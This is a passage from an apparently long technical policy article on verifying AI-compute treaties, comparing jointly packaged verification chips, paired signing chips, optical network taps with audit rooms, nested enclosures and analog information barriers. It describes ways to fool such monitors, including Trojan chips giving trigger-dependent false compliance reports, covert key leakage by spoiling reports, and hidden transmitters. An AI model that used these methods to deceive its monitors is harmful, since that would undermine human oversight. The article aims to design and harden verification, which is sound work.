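Suppose instead that each state packages 5,000 chips, and a random draw that neither controls assigns every chip to a position in one country or the other. A cluster monitored by 100 chips would then get about 50 from the host's own plant. If any chip from the other state's plant could expose the whole cluster, the host could hide it only if all 100 chips came from its own plant, and the chance of that is less than one in 10³⁰. But if each chip monitors only the AI chips next to it, the host could hide about half the cluster. The exchange therefore protects the inspector only where several verification chips monitor the same AI chips.

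It also sends some of the altered chips to the other party. If a host altered 100 of the chips it packaged, about 50 would go to its rival, which could open them without asking permission. By opening 150 of the roughly 2,500 chips it received, the rival would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip. A chip that always reported compliance would also help the rival to cheat, though a careful attacker would make the false reports depend on a trigger that only its own side knew.

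The exchange does little for a host that fears spying, because half the chips beside its models would still come from the rival's plant. A single compromised chip may be enough to spy on it.

### Two chips that must agree

The strongest version puts one chip from each plant in every position and accepts a report only if both have signed it. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek et al., 2017) describes Myst, a device built on this principle from 120 smart-card chips. Each chip picks a random share of the signing key and first sends the others a hash of the matching public value, so no chip can choose its share after seeing the others' public values. The chips then add the public values to get one public key, and no chip ever holds the whole private key.

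If every chip in a group has to take part in signing, nobody can forge a signature or steal the key unless all of them are corrupt. Signing took about half a second regardless of how many chips took part, and the whole device, divided into groups of three, made 77 signatures a second. A verification chip that signs once a minute would need far less capacity.

Myst relies on an operator who sets it up honestly and supplies sound software. Two rival parties have no such operator, so each would have to check the code for itself. An ordinary signature from each chip on every report would be simpler than Myst and protect equally well against forgery. Each chip must also take its own readings, because two uncompromised chips given the same false data will produce matching reports.

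If a report needs both signatures, either chip can block it by failing. Each side could therefore put two chips in every position, and a report would be valid if at least one chip from each side signed it. That would use 40,000 chips instead of 10,000, which is affordable at a few dollars each.

Without further safeguards, pairing makes spying easier because it puts an inspector's chip in every position. The host can reduce the risk by wiring the inspector's chip so that it can only send data out through the host's chip, which recalculates each report and passes it on only if the results match exactly. A missing report would warn the inspector that something was wrong. The inspector's chip could still send a message by choosing which reports to spoil. Spoiling one report in every 1,000 would convey about 10 bits each time, so 26 spoiled reports could leak a 256-bit key. Cankaya suggests agreeing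 in advance on how many such faults to tolerate before investigating, and for this chip the limit should be very low.

### Choosing a package to look into

A state that receives chips from its rival's plant will want to look inside them. The usual moulded package makes this difficult, because metal and epoxy block infrared light on both sides of the die, and an X-ray shows little of the die's circuits.

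A cavity package, a small ceramic or metal box with a lid, leaves the chip's face uncovered. With a clear lid, an inspector could compare every wire with the drawing at any time and would quickly notice an added component. But the inspector could not see the logic because, as Huang points out, a grid of power wiring usually covers it. An attacker who gets the lid off can also reach the open face with probes and light. In 2002 Skorobogatov and Anderson showed that a camera flash could flip bits in an exposed microcontroller. As a compromise, CMC Microsystems, which arranges packaging for Canadian researchers, offers a ring of resin that can cover the wires and leave the middle of the die visible.

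Mounting the die face down exposes its back instead, so inspectors can use Huang's infrared method. This gives them the best view of the die possible while the chip stays on its circuit board, though the solder joints underneath remain hidden. A plant with only wire bonders could make such a package, because some wire bonders, including one at Arkansas, can also leave small gold bumps on the pads. But the exposed back can be a security risk. In 2018, Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues used a laser to read a secret key through the exposed back of a commercial chip.

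Huang designed his method for owners who trust no vendor and hold their own keys. A treaty host also has good reason to look for spying circuits in the inspector's chip, but it is the party most likely to attack the chip for its key. The parties could first have the host inspect the bare chip on its circuit board while the chip holds no secrets. Both sides would then watch someone cover the chip in opaque epoxy sprinkled with glitter, which Huang suggests for owners who fear physical attacks, and photograph the pattern. The chip would create its key only after that.

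Once the cover is on, the host can't inspect that chip again. The host could still take a few chips out of service, have their keys cancelled, and open them. If the two sides use paired chips, only the inspector's chip needs this treatment. The host can package its own chip however it likes, or use a different design, because the inspector doesn't rely on it.

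## Can a treaty do without a chip that both sides trust?

Joint packaging is meant to produce a chip that both rivals accept. In a 2026 paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya advises researchers to give that goal very low priority. Cankaya argues that a state should rely only on processors made and assembled at home, because there is no accepted way to prove that an electronic system contains no hidden weakness.

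A new chip would also take years to design and make, while Cankaya wants equipment that states could install within weeks or months, ideally for less than 1 per cent of the cost of the AI hardware it monitors. The paper is a working draft, and Cankaya invites experts to find its mistakes.

### Separate computers and shared glass

In Cankaya's system, each side relies only on its own computers, and both sides inspect the optical parts that carry data between them. The host's AI servers sit in an isolated area, and all their traffic with the outside world passes through monitored fibres.

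1. The inspector's device reads the traffic and calculates hashes that would change if the data did.
2. The hashes leave through an optical splitter, which sends the host an identical copy. The host calculates the same hashes from its own record of the traffic, so it would notice if the inspector's device sent anything else.
3. The host's equipment turns the outgoing light into an electrical signal and back into new light. This removes any message hidden in the colour or timing of the original. Another splitter returns a copy to the inspector's device, so the host cannot secretly alter the hashes.
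4. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the host must produce the data behind them. The data go to three small computer clusters in a sealed-off room in the host's building. The host trusts one cluster, the inspector trusts another, and a third party trusts the last.
5. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, reruns the AI computation and looks for broken rules. A verdict leaves the room only if the clusters agree.

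The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together. It has no logic that could contain a Trojan, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. If that is not enough, the parties could make the optical parts easy to replace, so that either side could take one to a laboratory at short notice.

Rerunning AI computations takes fast processors, which a state may not be able to make at home. Cankaya proposes that a small trusted computer give the fast processor the inputs but withhold the host's claimed answer, so that a rigged processor could not simply repeat it.

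Cankaya and colleagues use a similar approach for random numbers. Their gateway overwrites the parts of each network message where the host could hide data. The replacement values must be random, because predictable ones would let outsiders hijack connections, but anyone who chose the values could hide messages in them. The two sides therefore generate them jointly, using the same sealed-number method that could pick chips for sampling. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

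*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes another system in which neither side trusts the other's hardware. The inspector's equipment records hashes of encrypted traffic, and the host must later show that a permitted computation would have predicted a randomly chosen output. The better the prediction, the less room the output has to smuggle out the results of undeclared work.

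### What remains of the packaging problem

Cankaya and colleagues write that their gateway avoids supply-chain attacks such as a swapped die. That is true of attacks on a jointly trusted processor, because the gateway doesn't have one. But the inspector still relies on its own hashing device. If a packaging plant secretly worked for the host, it could put an impostor die in that device and have it send hashes of invented traffic. The host would confirm the hashes, and the invented records would pass later audits.

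The inspector therefore needs an assembly line it can trust for its own chips. This is still a big improvement, because a state can vet its own plants much more thoroughly than its rival's.

The system may be harder to build than the working paper suggests. Cankaya writes that it could in principle use off-the-shelf parts, but that is hard to reconcile with the rule about domestic manufacture. The hashing devices would probably be field-programmable gate arrays, and many of the fastest ones on sale are made in Taiwan. The receivers that turn light into bits also contain complex processors, and Cankaya concedes that securing their supply chain takes years even when only one government has to trust them.

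One remedy in the paper is to build each monitor from several devices with different suppliers and compare their outputs. The suppliers would have to be separate at every stage of production, including packaging, because outsourced packaging is so concentrated that devices from three brands might all have passed through one plant.

The host also has to worry about the inspector's packages. A hidden radio transmitter next to the correct die could send data without using the fibre. Cankaya's defences are shielding, jamming and sensors that listen for stray signals. They matter most in the audit room, where the inspector's computers handle the host's models and leaking even a few bits could do harm. That room might hold only three server racks, so the host could guard it closely.

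If the equipment is guarded continuously, the two sides need much less trust in the chip. Cankaya counts seals and fingerprints as useful extra layers, but expects cameras, sensors or guards to watch the equipment for as long as it is installed. If the inspector's side kept two posts staffed around the clock at each of 50 data centres, with five people per post, it would need 500 guards, who would cost $130 million a year at $5,000 per person per week. That is about a hundred times the one-off labour cost of the joint packaging procedure, though cameras could replace many of the guards.

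Guards in the data centre also cannot tell whether someone swapped a device before it arrived. The paper leaves the security of installation and earlier steps for later work, but it calls for random checks on which side made each device. Those checks would need something like the identity keys recorded at wafer probe.

### Paired processors and nested enclosures

Aarne and Petrie keep the guarantee processor next to the AI chip but divide its manufacture between two blocs. In their paired design, all the data pass through two chips built to the same specification, one from each bloc, and the device locks down if their outputs differ. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the device if they believed the blocs were not colluding. They suggest, as an example, that the cost of security might rise from 5 per cent to 10 per cent of the cost of the AI hardware, which would add $1,500 for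 a $30,000 AI chip.

Both blocs would still have to trust the circuit that compares the outputs and the enclosure that protects it. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's, so that an attacker from either bloc would have to break through the enclosure that the other bloc designed.

Nested enclosures would also protect a component that someone had added before they were closed, so both sides would need to inspect the comparator and watch the final assembly. Watching a box being closed is easier than watching a die being packaged, but the parties would have to do it for every AI chip under the treaty. At one minute each, a million devices would occupy 20 assembly stations around the clock for about five weeks.

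A device needs a comparator only if it must act on the result of the comparison, for example by locking the AI chip. If the device only reports, each government can compare the two signed reports at home.

Locking is also risky, because either processor could trigger it by giving a wrong answer. Each bloc could therefore switch off the other's AI chips, perhaps on a date fixed in advance. Aarne and Petrie raise a similar worry about a simpler arrangement in which each bloc makes the other's guarantee processors, but the worry applies to their paired design too. They think the simpler arrangement is more promising for enclosures, since each bloc would have good reason to make a strong one for its rival's chips. Adding a third processor from a neutral country and taking a majority vote would stop one bad chip from forging a result or causing a lock, but the neutral country would then need a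 sound packaging line as well.

### Electronics simple enough to inspect

Arms-control researchers have tried to make the jointly trusted part so simple that both sides can check all of it. Radiation detectors can confirm that a nuclear warhead is genuine, but the data also reveal secrets about its design, so researchers have worked on "information barriers", devices that process the data internally and show only a pass or a fail.

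*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) found that almost thirty years of work had produced no information barrier that satisfied both host and inspector. Most prototypes were too complex, and one ran a version of Windows XP. Kütt and Glaser built theirs around the 6502, a 1970s processor, in an Apple IIe. It detected subtle differences between radiation sources in two to three minutes.

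The 6502 has only 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have mapped its complete circuit from photographs. Kütt and Glaser argue that such a weak processor leaves very little room for a hidden function. They also think it implausible that its makers planted a flaw in the 1970s that would defeat a device nobody had yet designed.

The 6502's age is evidence about its original design, but not about any individual chip. Someone could put a new die in an old package, much as counterfeiters did with the FT232RL. Inspectors would easily catch this in the chips they opened, because the 6502's features are about 8 micrometres wide, large enough to see with an ordinary light microscope. But the 6502 has no built-in identity key, so only an unbroken chain of custody could protect the unopened chips.

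Old processors are also far too slow for a network tap. The 6502 in the prototype runs at 1 MHz, so even if it could process a byte on every clock cycle, which it can't, it would handle only 1 million bytes a second. A single 100-gigabit link carries 12.5 billion. The 6502 also has no protected place to store a signing key.

*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit with no processor, built from about 500 separate parts such as resistors, capacitors and transistors. Neutrons pass through the inspected object and reach a detector at times that depend on their energy. The circuit counts only those that arrive within agreed time windows and shows the total on a row of lights. In a demonstration, it distinguished highly enriched uranium, which stood in for a genuine warhead part, from depleted uranium,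 which stood in for a fake.

Only 15 of the parts handle the raw detector signal, so a host worried about leaks can concentrate on those. The transistors are also packaged dies, but a package with one transistor and three leads is about the easiest kind to X-ray. Many parts are common types that either side could buy almost anywhere. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still substitute a part during manufacture or shipping. They do not say how much destructive testing the parties would need, and their analysis does not cover the detector, its power supply or the cables.

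A circuit like this, with five hundred parts, could not replace a chip that signs reports, but it might work as the comparator in a paired device. Comparing two streams of bits takes only a few logic gates, and separate transistors can keep up with signed reports that arrive at a few hundred kilobits a second. But the comparator would have to work unattended in the host's building for years, whereas both sides are present during a warhead inspection.

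### The case for hardware in every AI chip

In an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, one of the guarantee processor's designers argues that monitoring that isn't based in the chip's hardware is too easy to undermine, and that software-only methods are extremely expensive for AI. The essay proposes a three-year programme of about $30 million to build and demonstrate a prototype. Besides checking and enforcing rules, the hardware could verify a chip's location and help protect models from theft.

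The software methods that need a lot of computing power include zero-knowledge proofs, which show that someone did a computation correctly without revealing its private inputs. Cankaya hopes they will eventually replace the audit room, and estimates that proving only a sample of requests would make them practical. One proof for a model with 13 billion parameters takes about 13 minutes on a single AI chip. If a host with 200,000 AI chips set aside 100 of them, it could prove about 10,800 randomly chosen requests a day. If every proof succeeded, inspectors could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.03 per cent of requests had broken the rules.

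Proofs would take about ten times the resources for a model 100 times larger, if the trend measured on smaller models continues. They also cannot yet efficiently reproduce the rounding errors of real AI chips. If researchers solve this, the inspector would still need its taps but no longer need its own computers in the audit room, so the packaging of fewer chips would matter.

A better argument for built-in hardware is that it moves with the chip, while a tap monitors only the building it is in. One reader of Cankaya's draft objected that the system needs at least a mutually trusted way to track AI chips. Cankaya agreed, but called the problem out of scope and more political than technical. Built-in hardware would not remove the need for tracking either. Aarne and Petrie would keep a registry, at least at first, because enclosures are not perfectly tamper-proof and older chips would lack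 the new hardware.

Another reader warned that requiring exactly repeatable computations would slow honest work and push it onto unmonitored chips. Cankaya replied that running a finished model is usually repeatable already. The reader accepted this but still expected trouble with training. The reader added that a cheat could hide among false alarms until inspectors learned to ignore the alarms. Built-in hardware would face the same problem if it relied on software to judge what an AI model was being used for.

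Built-in hardware does worst on packaging, because an AI accelerator is much harder to inspect than a chip with 64 wires. A treaty would also need the hardware in both countries' accelerators. Nvidia's revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centres was close to zero in August, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. American inspectors would therefore increasingly have to trust hardware inside Chinese-made chips, and Chinese inspectors would have to trust it inside American ones.

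The United States may soon require a simpler mechanism. The Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track the location of advanced AI chips and report suspected diversions to the US government. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress still has to pass. Only one government would have to trust the tracking, so the act could introduce it without settling who may package a chip for a rival.
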